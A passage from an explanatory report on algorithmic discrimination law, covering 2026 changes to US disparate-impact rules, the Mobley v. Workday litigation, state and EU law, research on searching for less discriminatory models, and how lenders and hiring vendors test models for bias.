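| Housing, including home loans (Fair Housing Act) | Agencies had to review pending cases | The Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act covers disparate impact |

The June opinion on Title VII keeps the three steps but changes what each requires. On the Office's reading, the applicant must first show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than an outside factor. An employer sued over its use of commuting distance, for example, might argue that segregated housing caused it. At the second step, a practice passes if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job related from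 the outset. At the third step, the alternative must serve the employer equally well, including on cost. The Office justifies this reading by arguing that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination.

This would turn the weakness that Barocas and Selbst described into official doctrine. Almost any model that predicts something useful would pass, and the employer might not need to validate it. But the Office speaks for the executive branch and doesn't bind the courts. Title VII puts the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer, in a provision that doesn't mention intent. The Office also has to account for *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court imposed liability despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. It argues that the finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test on the day Title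 VII took effect. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place.

The change in credit law goes further because it alters the rule that lenders follow. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, published the change on 22 April 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Bureau expressly removed the "effects test", the credit-law name for disparate impact. The Bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination.

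Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lenders' models for discrimination sued in Washington in May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 and the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court, where the Bureau may well win because the Act lacks the wording on which courts have usually based disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association brought a second suit in October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. For now, a model that scores credit card applicants faces no disparate-impact test under the federal credit rule, but a mortgage model still faces one under the Fair Housing Act.

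### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits matter more now that the agencies are withdrawing, and the most closely watched one concerns hiring software. Workday sells employers software for handling job applications, including features that compare applicants with the job. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, and three other applicants later joined him. Between them they allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

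Workday first argued that it doesn't hire anyone. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, ruled that it could still be liable as its customers' agent because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can choose to join. Workday then argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law at all. Lin disagreed, though HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken Workday's position.

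She has since ruled for the applicants twice more. On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California's civil rights law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to use California law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In early July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age question, the most recent ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

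None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate, and the applicants are finding it hard to show that they do. On 29 May another judge held that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege applied because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results. Kleinberg and his co-authors expected models to make discrimination easier to prove, but only if outsiders could examine the models, and under this ruling a company can keep its test results from the people suing it.

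In November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, that each employer configures its own features, and that the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data didn't include it. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. These arguments concern the first step of a disparate-impact claim, where the applicants must tie the disparity to a particular practice. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

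### The states

Colorado had gone furthest with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect in that form. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department sought to join the case with an equal-protection challenge, according to Alston Privacy (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law covers only automated tools that companies use for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent discrimination. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, adds in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that companies no longer need a risk-management programme.

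Other states have kept ordinary discrimination law and clarified that it applies to software. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Since 1 October, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they used AI, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

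### Europe

European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact and occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Once the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the decision maker has to prove this justification. A rule isn't necessary if a less harmful one would serve the aim as well, so the employer or lender has to address possible alternatives, whereas in the United States the applicant would have to find them. An accurate model may still pass, but predictive accuracy alone is a weaker defence than in the United States.

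Direct discrimination generally can't be justified in this way, and it doesn't require intent. In a 1990 English case, a council let people of pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay when his wife did not. The House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only meant to help pensioners. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some models that rely on proxies also discriminate directly. The argument is strongest when a proxy matches the group exactly, as pension age did, but most proxies in a model match it only roughly.

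The EU's equality directives cover race and sex in both employment and services, but age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment. If a credit model rejects an older person because of age, that person has to rely on national law.

The EU AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most tools for hiring and credit assessment, must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives a standards committee time to write down how companies can comply. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal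 data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so a European developer may find it easier to collect the kind of information that was missing in the Workday case.

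## Must a firm search for a less discriminatory model?

At the third step of a disparate-impact case, a rejected applicant can still win by producing a less discriminatory algorithm that works equally well. Most predictive models have such an alternative, but someone has to find it. Alternatives exist because many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity.

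### Why equally accurate models disagree

Suppose the best achievable model misjudges one person in ten. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that for a group of ten people there are ten such models, each wrong about a different person. With thousands of applicants, there are vastly more ways to distribute the same number of errors, and some treat groups more equally than others. The lender from earlier sections had 1,000 applicants in each group, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B would repay. The table compares the lender's original model with a possible alternative.

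| | Original model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: repayers and defaulters approved | 400 and 100 | 385 and 85 |
| Group B: repayers and defaulters approved | 160 and 160 | 175 and 175 |
| Total repayers and defaulters approved | 560 and 260 | 560 and 260 |
| Approval rates, A and B | 50% and 32% | 47% and 35% |

Both models predict correctly for 80% of applicants, and the lender makes the same number of good and bad loans with either. The gap in approval rates is 18 percentage points with one and 12 with the other.

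The model a firm ends up with depends partly on chance. Many training methods use random numbers, so a different random seed (the number that starts the sequence) gives a different model. Developers also split their records at random into training and test sets, and a different split changes the result. The model also depends on deliberate choices, such as which inputs to include, how to fill in missing answers, and whether 12 or 20 weeks without payment counts as a default. With unlimited data, there would be one best model for a given target and set of inputs, but real datasets are too small to tell the leading candidates apart.

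A developer who compares models only by accuracy is unlikely to pick the one with the smallest disparity. Black and colleagues cite an experiment in which Amanda Coston and others varied one stage in building a criminal risk tool. Coston's team found models with accuracy within 1% of the original's and a racial disparity in selection rates more than 10% lower.

### The argument for a duty to search

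Black and colleagues, who include Barocas and Pauline Kim, argue that before firms use a model, the law should require them to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one. To find one herself, an applicant would need the firm's model, its training data, technical skill and computing time, and she usually has none of these. The firm already compares candidate models, and could measure the gap between groups for each with little extra work.

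They base the duty on the second step of a disparate-impact case, where the firm must show that its practice is necessary. They argue that the firm didn't need the model it used if a modest search would have found an equally good one with a smaller gap. The applicant could still win at the third step by finding an alternative that a reasonable search had missed. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote.

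A firm would have to obtain or estimate applicants' group membership, measure disparities before and after launch, search for alternatives, and decide whether to adopt them. It would also have to record why it stopped searching, but it would not have to find the least discriminatory model possible. How much it should spend would depend on the cost, proven practice in its industry, and the size of the disparity. It should always make an improvement that pays for itself, such as buying an extra input that narrows the gap and improves predictions enough to cover the price. It could not use the money already spent on a model as an excuse if it had built the model without checking for disparities.

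In 2019, Matthew Scherer, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich drew the opposite conclusion from multiplicity. Since no search is guaranteed to find the fairest model, they thought it unfair to penalise an employer for missing it. They would hold an employer liable for past decisions only if it had considered a less discriminatory model and rejected it. But an employer could avoid that liability by never measuring disparities, and Black and colleagues want the law to encourage firms to search for less discriminatory models.

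Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, agree that it is much easier to test alternatives to a model than to a manager's judgement. They don't think new law is the priority, because in their view existing law works well for models and applicants mainly lack information. They want firms to report outcomes by group and regulators to have a right to audit. Those reports would help an applicant prove a disparity, but they would not give her the training data she needs to build an alternative model, so they don't replace a duty on firms to search for one.

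Since the federal credit rule dropped disparate impact in July 2026, the argument for a duty to search is strongest in employment, in housing and under state law.

### The Upstart search

The most detailed public example comes from Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans. Civil rights groups objected to its use of applicants' education, and in December 2020 the company agreed to let an independent monitor test its model. Logan Koepke and Mingwei Hsu, who co-wrote *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, advised one of the groups involved.

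The monitor found that the model approved black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white ones. It then trained models on different subsets of the same inputs and varied the settings that control training. It estimated the uncertainty in Upstart's own performance measure to decide which of these models were equally good. One alternative narrowed the gaps for both black and Hispanic applicants, and its performance stayed within the 68% uncertainty range. Another narrowed them further, but its performance stayed only within the wider 95% range.

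Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted its original model despite the uncertainty about its performance, so any model within that range of uncertainty should also meet its needs. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a result inside the range shows only that the data can't rule out equal performance. Upstart and the civil rights groups did agree that regulators should explain how to judge such alternatives.

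The search took almost two years, and Upstart replaced the model before the search ended. Black and colleagues think searching during development would probably have been quicker and cheaper, and would have spared some borrowers a disadvantage.

### Why good results on past data are not enough

A court comparing a firm's model with a proposed alternative has two sets of data: the records the firm used to build its model, where the outcomes are known, and the records of applicants it has judged since. The newer data show how many people in each group the firm approved, but not how accurate the model was, since recent borrowers haven't finished repaying and refused applicants never got a loan. Measuring accuracy on the old data and disparity on the new might therefore seem natural.

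Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that this test is far too easy to pass. If no two applicants have identical inputs, some decision rule always has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data. One such rule approves every past borrower who repaid, rejects every one who didn't, and approves all the newer applicants. Both groups of new applicants then have an approval rate of 100%, but the rule is useless for deciding about the next person who applies.

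No court would accept that rule, but no sharp line separates it from ordinary models. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, copies the outcome of the most similar past case, so it is also perfectly accurate on the data it learned from. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one reasonably projected to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity.

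Developers normally make such projections by testing a model on data they held back. By the time of a lawsuit, both sides may have had access to all the data, leaving none for such a test. If the two models are of the same type, the court can still compare their measured results. But if an applicant offers a large neural network as the alternative to a simple formula, the court has to judge whether the network has merely memorised the data. It can't settle that with statistics alone, so the definition relies on a standard of reasonableness.

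Which data to use also depends on the purpose of the case. Suppose two models look identical during development, the firm picks one, and data from later applicants show that the other has a smaller gap. It would be unfair to say the firm should have known. But if the court wants to improve future decisions, it should use everything it now knows and order the firm to switch. Laufer and colleagues do not resolve this tension.

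### How small can the gap be?

A firm may argue that it can't be as accurate without the gap, because the groups have different base rates. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. In the lender's example, a perfect rule would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The only errors that narrow this 30-point gap are refusing someone in group A who would repay and approving someone in group B who would default. Each group has 1,000 people, so each of these errors narrows the gap by a tenth of a point. Closing it takes 300 errors in 2,000 decisions, which lowers accuracy to 85%.

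For any model with an accuracy of 85% or less, there is therefore an equally accurate rule with no gap. At 90% accuracy, only 200 errors are available, so the smallest possible gap is 10 points. In general, the highest accuracy possible without a gap is

1 − (smaller group's share of applicants) × (difference in base rates).

The theorem itself allows the two kinds of error to have different costs. It measures a rule's usefulness as *U* = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ says how much false positives count. The highest value possible without a gap is

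*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the groups' base rates (*p*₁ is the higher), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of repayers and defaulters. The minimum corresponds to whichever kind of error costs less.

The lender's model is only 80% accurate, so the difference in base rates can't by itself justify its 18-point gap. But the rule used to prove this requires knowing every outcome in advance, which is impossible in practice. The rule may also close the gap by refusing 300 good borrowers in group A, a clear case of levelling down. The theorem refutes a firm's claim that no better rule could exist, but doesn't show that the firm could have found one.

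### How hard is the search?

A firm might also object that the search is too hard for a computer. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows every applicant's true chance of repaying. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof starts from another problem in that family, which is to decide whether any numbers in a list of positive and negative whole numbers add up to zero. In the list 7, 5, −3 and −4, for example, 7, −3 and −4 do. Each number becomes a type of applicant. People of the same type have identical inputs, so a rule must approve all of them or none. A positive number adds that many pairs of people to group A, and a negative number does the same for group B. Extra people are added to make the groups the same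 size. Approving a set of types then gives equal approval rates exactly when their numbers add up to zero. The firm's starting model has such a tiny gap in approval rates that only exact equality would improve on it. A method that could always find an improvement would therefore solve the number problem too.

This construction also shows why the result is weak in practice, since the difficulty lies in removing the last trace of a gap. If the firm accepts a result within a small tolerance ε of the best possible, Laufer and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with *n*³/ε, where *n* is the size of the population. Ten times the precision takes ten times as long. So if an applicant finds a model with a much smaller gap, the firm can't use NP-completeness as an excuse. The method assumes full knowledge of the population, but other researchers have developed ways to find approximate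 solutions from ordinary training data for several types of model.

For simple models, a firm may be able to find the exact minimum gap. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun considered linear models, which score each applicant by a weighted sum of the inputs. They limited both the false positive and false negative rates and searched a fixed dataset with a mixed-integer programme, according to Laufer and colleagues. This is like the linear programme used for individual fairness, except that some unknowns, such as whether to approve a person, must be whole numbers. Software for such problems divides the possibilities into branches and discards any branch that can't beat the best solution so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no better solution exists. That proof covers only linear models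 on that dataset, and a different model might have a smaller gap among new applicants.

### What a simple search finds

Laufer and colleagues also tried a very simple search on the Adult income data and the German credit data. They trained 100 models of the same type, changing only the random seed or the sample of training records. They picked the model with the smallest gap on one set of held-back data and measured its results on another. For the Adult data, the table compares the chosen model with the average of all 100. Usefulness is TPR − λ × FPR, as in the theorem.

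| Type of model and what varied | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | How often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

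All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. The two random-forest searches also improved usefulness, but usefulness fell with logistic regression. On the much smaller German dataset, which had little disparity to begin with, no reduction was significant. The reductions are modest, but the search took little computation and did not examine the inputs or the target.

The last column is evidence against the rule that Scherer, King and Mrkonich proposed. In the random-forest searches, one of the 99 rejected models usually turned out to have a smaller gap than the chosen one. Under that rule, an employer that searched in good faith could be liable for having "considered and rejected" the rejected model with the smaller gap.

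A search can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 models each have a true gap of 10 points and approve about half of applicants. If a firm tests each model on a fresh sample of 500 people per group, chance alone moves the measured gap by about 3 points either way. The lowest of the 100 measurements will typically be near 2 points, even though that model's true gap is also 10. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Yasmine Hall call the deliberate or careless use of such results D-hacking. An applicant can do it too, by searching through models until one happens to look fair on the firm's data. To guard against this, Black and colleagues recommend testing the chosen model again on data that was not used to choose it.

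### When may a firm stop?

Critics worry that the search has no end, because another model might always have a smaller gap. In 2022 the consultant Richard Pace complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays, Laufer and colleagues propose one in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2026). The firm may stop when it expects one more model to reduce the disparity by at most *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of training another model and *b* is the value of removing one unit of disparity. For example, if each model costs $50 to train and check, and removing one percentage point is worth $10,000, the firm may stop when it expects another model to remove no more than 0.005 points.

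The firm can calculate an upper limit on the expected reduction, but not its exact value, because it doesn't know what further training would produce. The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. That improvement can't be larger than the smallest gap so far, because the gap can't fall below zero.

As for the chance, if the firm trains *t* + 1 models in the same random way, each is equally likely to have the smallest gap. The next model therefore beats the previous *t* with an average probability of 1/(*t* + 1). The firm might have had an unlucky run, however, so Hays and colleagues prove a more cautious limit for *t* > 1:

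chance of improvement ≤ 1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds after every model in the sequence, so the firm can check it as often as it likes and stop at any time. Doing so would invalidate an ordinary statistical test. The firm can then show a court the calculation as a certificate that more retraining was unlikely to help much. The table uses δ = 5% and a best gap so far of 10 points.

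| Models trained | Limit on the chance of improvement | Limit on the expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.012 points |

These limits hold however the gaps are distributed. If models with smaller gaps are never more common than models with larger ones, the limits on the expected reduction halve. In practice, the firm must measure gaps on limited data, so the chosen model's measured gap tends to be too low. The guarantee then holds only if this understatement doesn't shrink as the search continues.

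In the $50 example, the firm would have to train about 26,000 models to obtain the certificate. This would cost $1.3 million, while removing the whole 10-point gap is worth only $100,000. The method therefore suits models that are very cheap to train, or firms that can justify stronger assumptions.

Hays and colleagues used three types of model to predict income, employment in Alabama and mortgage lending in New York, and compared white people with everyone else. They trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples for every combination of dataset and model type, and each model cost about $0.00004. The gap between the two groups was often about 20 percentage points larger in the worst model than in the best, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five points. Choosing the model with the smallest gap usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest loss, about 5%, was for random forests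 on the mortgage data.

The true gains from further training fell quickly. After about 60 models, training one more reduced the gap by hundredths of a percent on average, and for several combinations the gain was extremely small after fewer than ten. Because the stopping rule uses cautious limits, following it generally meant training tens more models than a firm with full knowledge would have. The difference was larger for logistic regression and for the mortgage data.

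These results answer the complaint about endless searches, at least for retraining, but they may not apply exactly to a large lender. Each sample had 3,000 people. A large lender may have millions of records, so its models would probably vary less and cost more to train.

The certificate has two larger gaps. First, it covers only one training procedure, so a firm could try nothing but new random seeds while keeping a bad target. More seeds would not have fixed the hospital tool, which predicted cost instead of illness. Second, the certificate takes the value of reducing disparity as given. A firm that cares little about disparity could stop almost at once and still have a valid certificate, so a court or regulator would have to decide what value is reasonable. Outsiders can at least estimate how much a firm valued reducing disparity from the point where it stopped searching.

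### Is it lawful to choose a model by its racial results?

A firm that searches for a less discriminatory model has to compare how candidate models affect racial groups, and choose partly on that basis. Black and colleagues think this should not count as disparate treatment if the firm uses race only to test finished models. In that case, the models don't take race as an input, and no applicant's score depends on it. Training methods that use race to adjust the model carry more legal risk, which is one reason Black and colleagues prefer a search over many models.

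The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, read literally, would forbid even a search that uses race only for testing, because the firm's purpose is to narrow a racial gap. Kim and Eisler also see the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions as a sign of resistance to disparate-impact law. But they note that a later administration can reverse the Office's opinion.

Multiplicity gives firms a good reply. A firm has to choose among equally accurate models somehow, and firms usually just accept whichever one a random seed produced. Nobody has a right to be judged by that particular model. But an applicant whom the discarded model would have approved could say that the firm discarded it because of the race of the people it favoured. A court that looks at the firm's motive might agree, but a court that asks whether the chosen model treats anyone differently by race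 would find that it doesn't.

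## What do organisations do about fairness in practice?

American lenders have tested credit models for discrimination for decades, probably longer than anyone else has tested algorithms for it. Little was known about how they do this, partly because bank supervision is confidential. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen, Barocas and three colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations.

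The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and spoke to nobody from a small lender or a state regulator. Some participants may have made their work sound better than it was, or left things out for legal reasons. Interviews like these can reveal the steps in a procedure and why staff think they follow them, but not how many lenders follow each step or whether more black applicants got loans as a result.

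### How a lender reviews a model

Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated team for fairness work, and almost all described a formal testing procedure. Staff usually start by rating each model by how directly it affects customers, so a model that approves or prices loans gets the deepest review.

Staff then review the model's inputs to guard against disparate treatment. They check that no input is a protected attribute or an obvious proxy for one, and that each has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They also measure how closely each input correlates with protected attributes. A former regulator said lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs. Red inputs are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible connection to credit. This review catches strong proxies like neighbourhood, but it can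 miss weak proxies that reveal group membership only in combination.

Only the riskiest models go on to a test for disparate impact. Participants mentioned three main measures:

- The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by another's, as in the four-fifths rule.
- The marginal effect is the difference between those rates in percentage points.
- The standardised mean difference compares average scores and divides the gap by the standard deviation. If two groups average 0.60 and 0.66 and the standard deviation is 0.20, it is 0.3.

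Lenders choose their own fairness measures and decide how large a gap has to be before they act, because regulators never specified either. One institution compares the default rate its model predicts for each group with that group's past default rate, and treats the model as low risk if the two match. This is close to a calibration check, which a lender can pass despite very large gaps in approval rates.

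Another lawyer's bank often skips the statistical test for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because the bank isn't sure what it would change. Lenders that do test mostly look at race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics. An engineer said firms had little interest in those because regulators seemed satisfied.

### Guessing an applicant's race

To compare groups, a lender has to know who belongs to them. Mortgage applicants may state their race, but lenders generally don't have this information for other loans. They can ask borrowers but are wary of doing so. One reason may be that a lender that collects such data must by law test for discrimination.

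Most therefore estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with figures on where members of each group live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and a black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a particular neighbourhood. The weights are 0.5 × 4 and 0.5 × 1, so a person with that surname who lives there has an 80% chance of being black. The lender can count that applicant as 0.8 of a black applicant and 0.2 of a white one when it calculates approval rates.

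The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. Even when the probabilities are right, the estimated gap can be badly wrong. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 applicants, one with 80 black and 20 white applicants and the other with 20 black and 80 white, and surnames add no information. In both places the lender approves 40% of black applicants and 60% of white ones.

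| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Estimated from neighbourhood | 46.4% | 53.6% | 0.87 |

The estimate shrinks a 20-point gap to about 7 points because the method can't separate black and white applicants who live in the same place. As a result, a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. The estimate would be exact if the lender's decisions depended only on neighbourhood.

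The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described BISG in a 2014 paper. Black and colleagues found that this official acceptance gave lenders a way to test at all and made practice more uniform, but also gave them a reason not to ask people their race. Lenders have no established method of this kind for most other characteristics, such as disability.

### Removing one input at a time

A lender that finds a disparity usually looks for a less discriminatory model by drop-one analysis. Staff remove one input, retrain the model, and record how the disparity and the accuracy change. They then put the input back and remove the next. If one of these models reduces the disparity with an acceptable loss of accuracy, the lender can adopt it.

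Removing one input at a time takes little computation and is easy to explain to an examiner, but it tests very few of the possible combinations of inputs. A model with 30 inputs has 30 versions with one input missing, and more than a billion possible combinations. If two inputs carry the same information about race, removing either one changes almost nothing. Several participants said the method no longer works for complex models, and one engineer called it "an old school method".

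A few lenders go much further, training thousands of models with different designs and picking the fairest among those whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. At one firm, the lawyers approved such a search because it used demographic data only to compare finished models. Another team used generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other, and found this far more effective than drop-one analysis.

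Most lenders avoid methods that use race during training because they fear a claim of disparate treatment. Black and colleagues think lenders are more cautious than the law requires. But this caution makes the weakest remedy feel safest and keeps lenders from using many of the methods that researchers have developed.

### The wall between builders and testers

The same fear determines who may see the data. At many lenders, the people who build models have no access to applicants' race or sex, and a separate compliance team does the testing. Some builders are not even allowed to see the results. One engineer described being told to change a model but not what was wrong with it, which led to a long exchange of revised versions.

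Separating model builders from fairness work made more sense when models were small and easy to rebuild. The separation helps a lender show that nobody put race into a model, but it also means that builders choose the target and inputs without considering fairness, at an early stage when problems may be easiest to correct. One engineer who tried to involve model builders in fairness work made little progress and left the company partly for that reason.

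Some lenders have started to loosen the arrangement. In one version, the builders finish their best model, formally close that stage, and only then test it for disparities. Another lender gives builders a tool that reports a model's estimated bias without showing anyone's race. The lender limits how many times they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer demographic information from the results. The limit also makes it harder to keep trying models until one looks fair by chance.

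### Who decides whether to adopt the fairer model?

The fair lending team advises business executives, who make the final decision. Executives can reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. They also decide how much performance the lender will give up for fairness, and participants said executives nearly always set that limit case by case.

Many lenders would give up almost no predictive performance to make their models fairer. A former regulator had seen several refuse any loss, citing their interest in profit. One vendor said that modellers would argue over a change of 0.000001 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter.

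Another participant thought such strictness was inconsistent. Lenders expect a model to get worse as conditions change, and may let its performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Suppose a model scores 0.50 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, which captures how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers. A lender that tolerates a 5% decline would keep using it at 0.475, yet some modellers would reject a fairer alternative that scored 0.49 from the start. That lender would struggle to claim that a difference of 0.01 makes a model unusable, though it could reply that it can't avoid the decline over time, whereas it would be choosing a model with a lower score.

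If a lender wants to keep a model with a disparity, its staff write a memo justifying the choice to regulators. The memo lists the inputs, the test results, any fairer models they found, and why the lender didn't adopt them. One engineer said many institutions mainly want to give "a credible performance" of a search for fairer models. The paperwork can therefore be complete even if nobody seriously looked for one.

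### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Participants said they did this work mainly because of government examiners. Federal financial regulators can inspect a lender routinely, even if they don't suspect discrimination, and tell it to fix weaknesses before any formal case begins. A lawyer at one institution said its documented searches had more to do with avoiding "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than with the risk of being sued.

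An examiner can ask to see a lender's tests for discrimination without waiting for a complaint, while a lawsuit depends on a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination and can find evidence of it. Examinations also recur, so a lender has a reason to keep a permanent team and up-to-date records.

Lawsuits over algorithms have also been rare. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) searched legal databases and the web for American civil enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination and found 15 that met their criteria. These included court cases and complaints to regulators, and covered housing, employment, insurance and criminal justice. The search would have missed cases that settled privately, but the small number fits what the lenders' staff said about their priorities.

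The participants' account is good evidence of what motivated them but weaker evidence that examinations reduce discrimination, because nobody compared borrowers' outcomes with and without examinations. One vendor did offer a rough comparison with insurance. This vendor saw no regular bias testing there and thought companies would not start unless required to.

Examinations also depend on the government's interest. The Bureau practically ended its reviews for disparate impact when it announced in a memo that it would not act on statistical evidence alone, and it later removed disparate impact from the credit rule. The interviews took place before the rule changed, so lenders may have cut back since.

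### What hiring vendors claimed

No regulator routinely examines employers the way bank examiners check banks. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission mostly acts on complaints, and many employers buy their screening software from vendors. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Manish Raghavan, Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy examined what 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments said publicly about their products, which included games, questionnaires and recorded video interviews that software scored.

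Most of the vendors mentioned bias, but few explained how they tested for it. Those that gave details often relied on the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention, which they used as a design target. A vendor would build a model, compare the groups' selection rates, remove inputs that contributed to a disparity, and retrain until the ratio was high enough.

A vendor can meet such a target even if its model predicts job performance much less well for one group. A ratio measured on a vendor's own data may also change when an employer with different applicants uses the tool. The four researchers had only vendors' public statements, so they could not assess whether the products worked as described.

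### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make such information public with Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Auditors report selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, and divide each rate by the highest one. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may keep using the tool.

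For tools that give scores, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The ratio would be a perfect 1, but an employer that interviewed the top 20 would see no women.

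The city's rules also leave much of the audit's design open. For example, they don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

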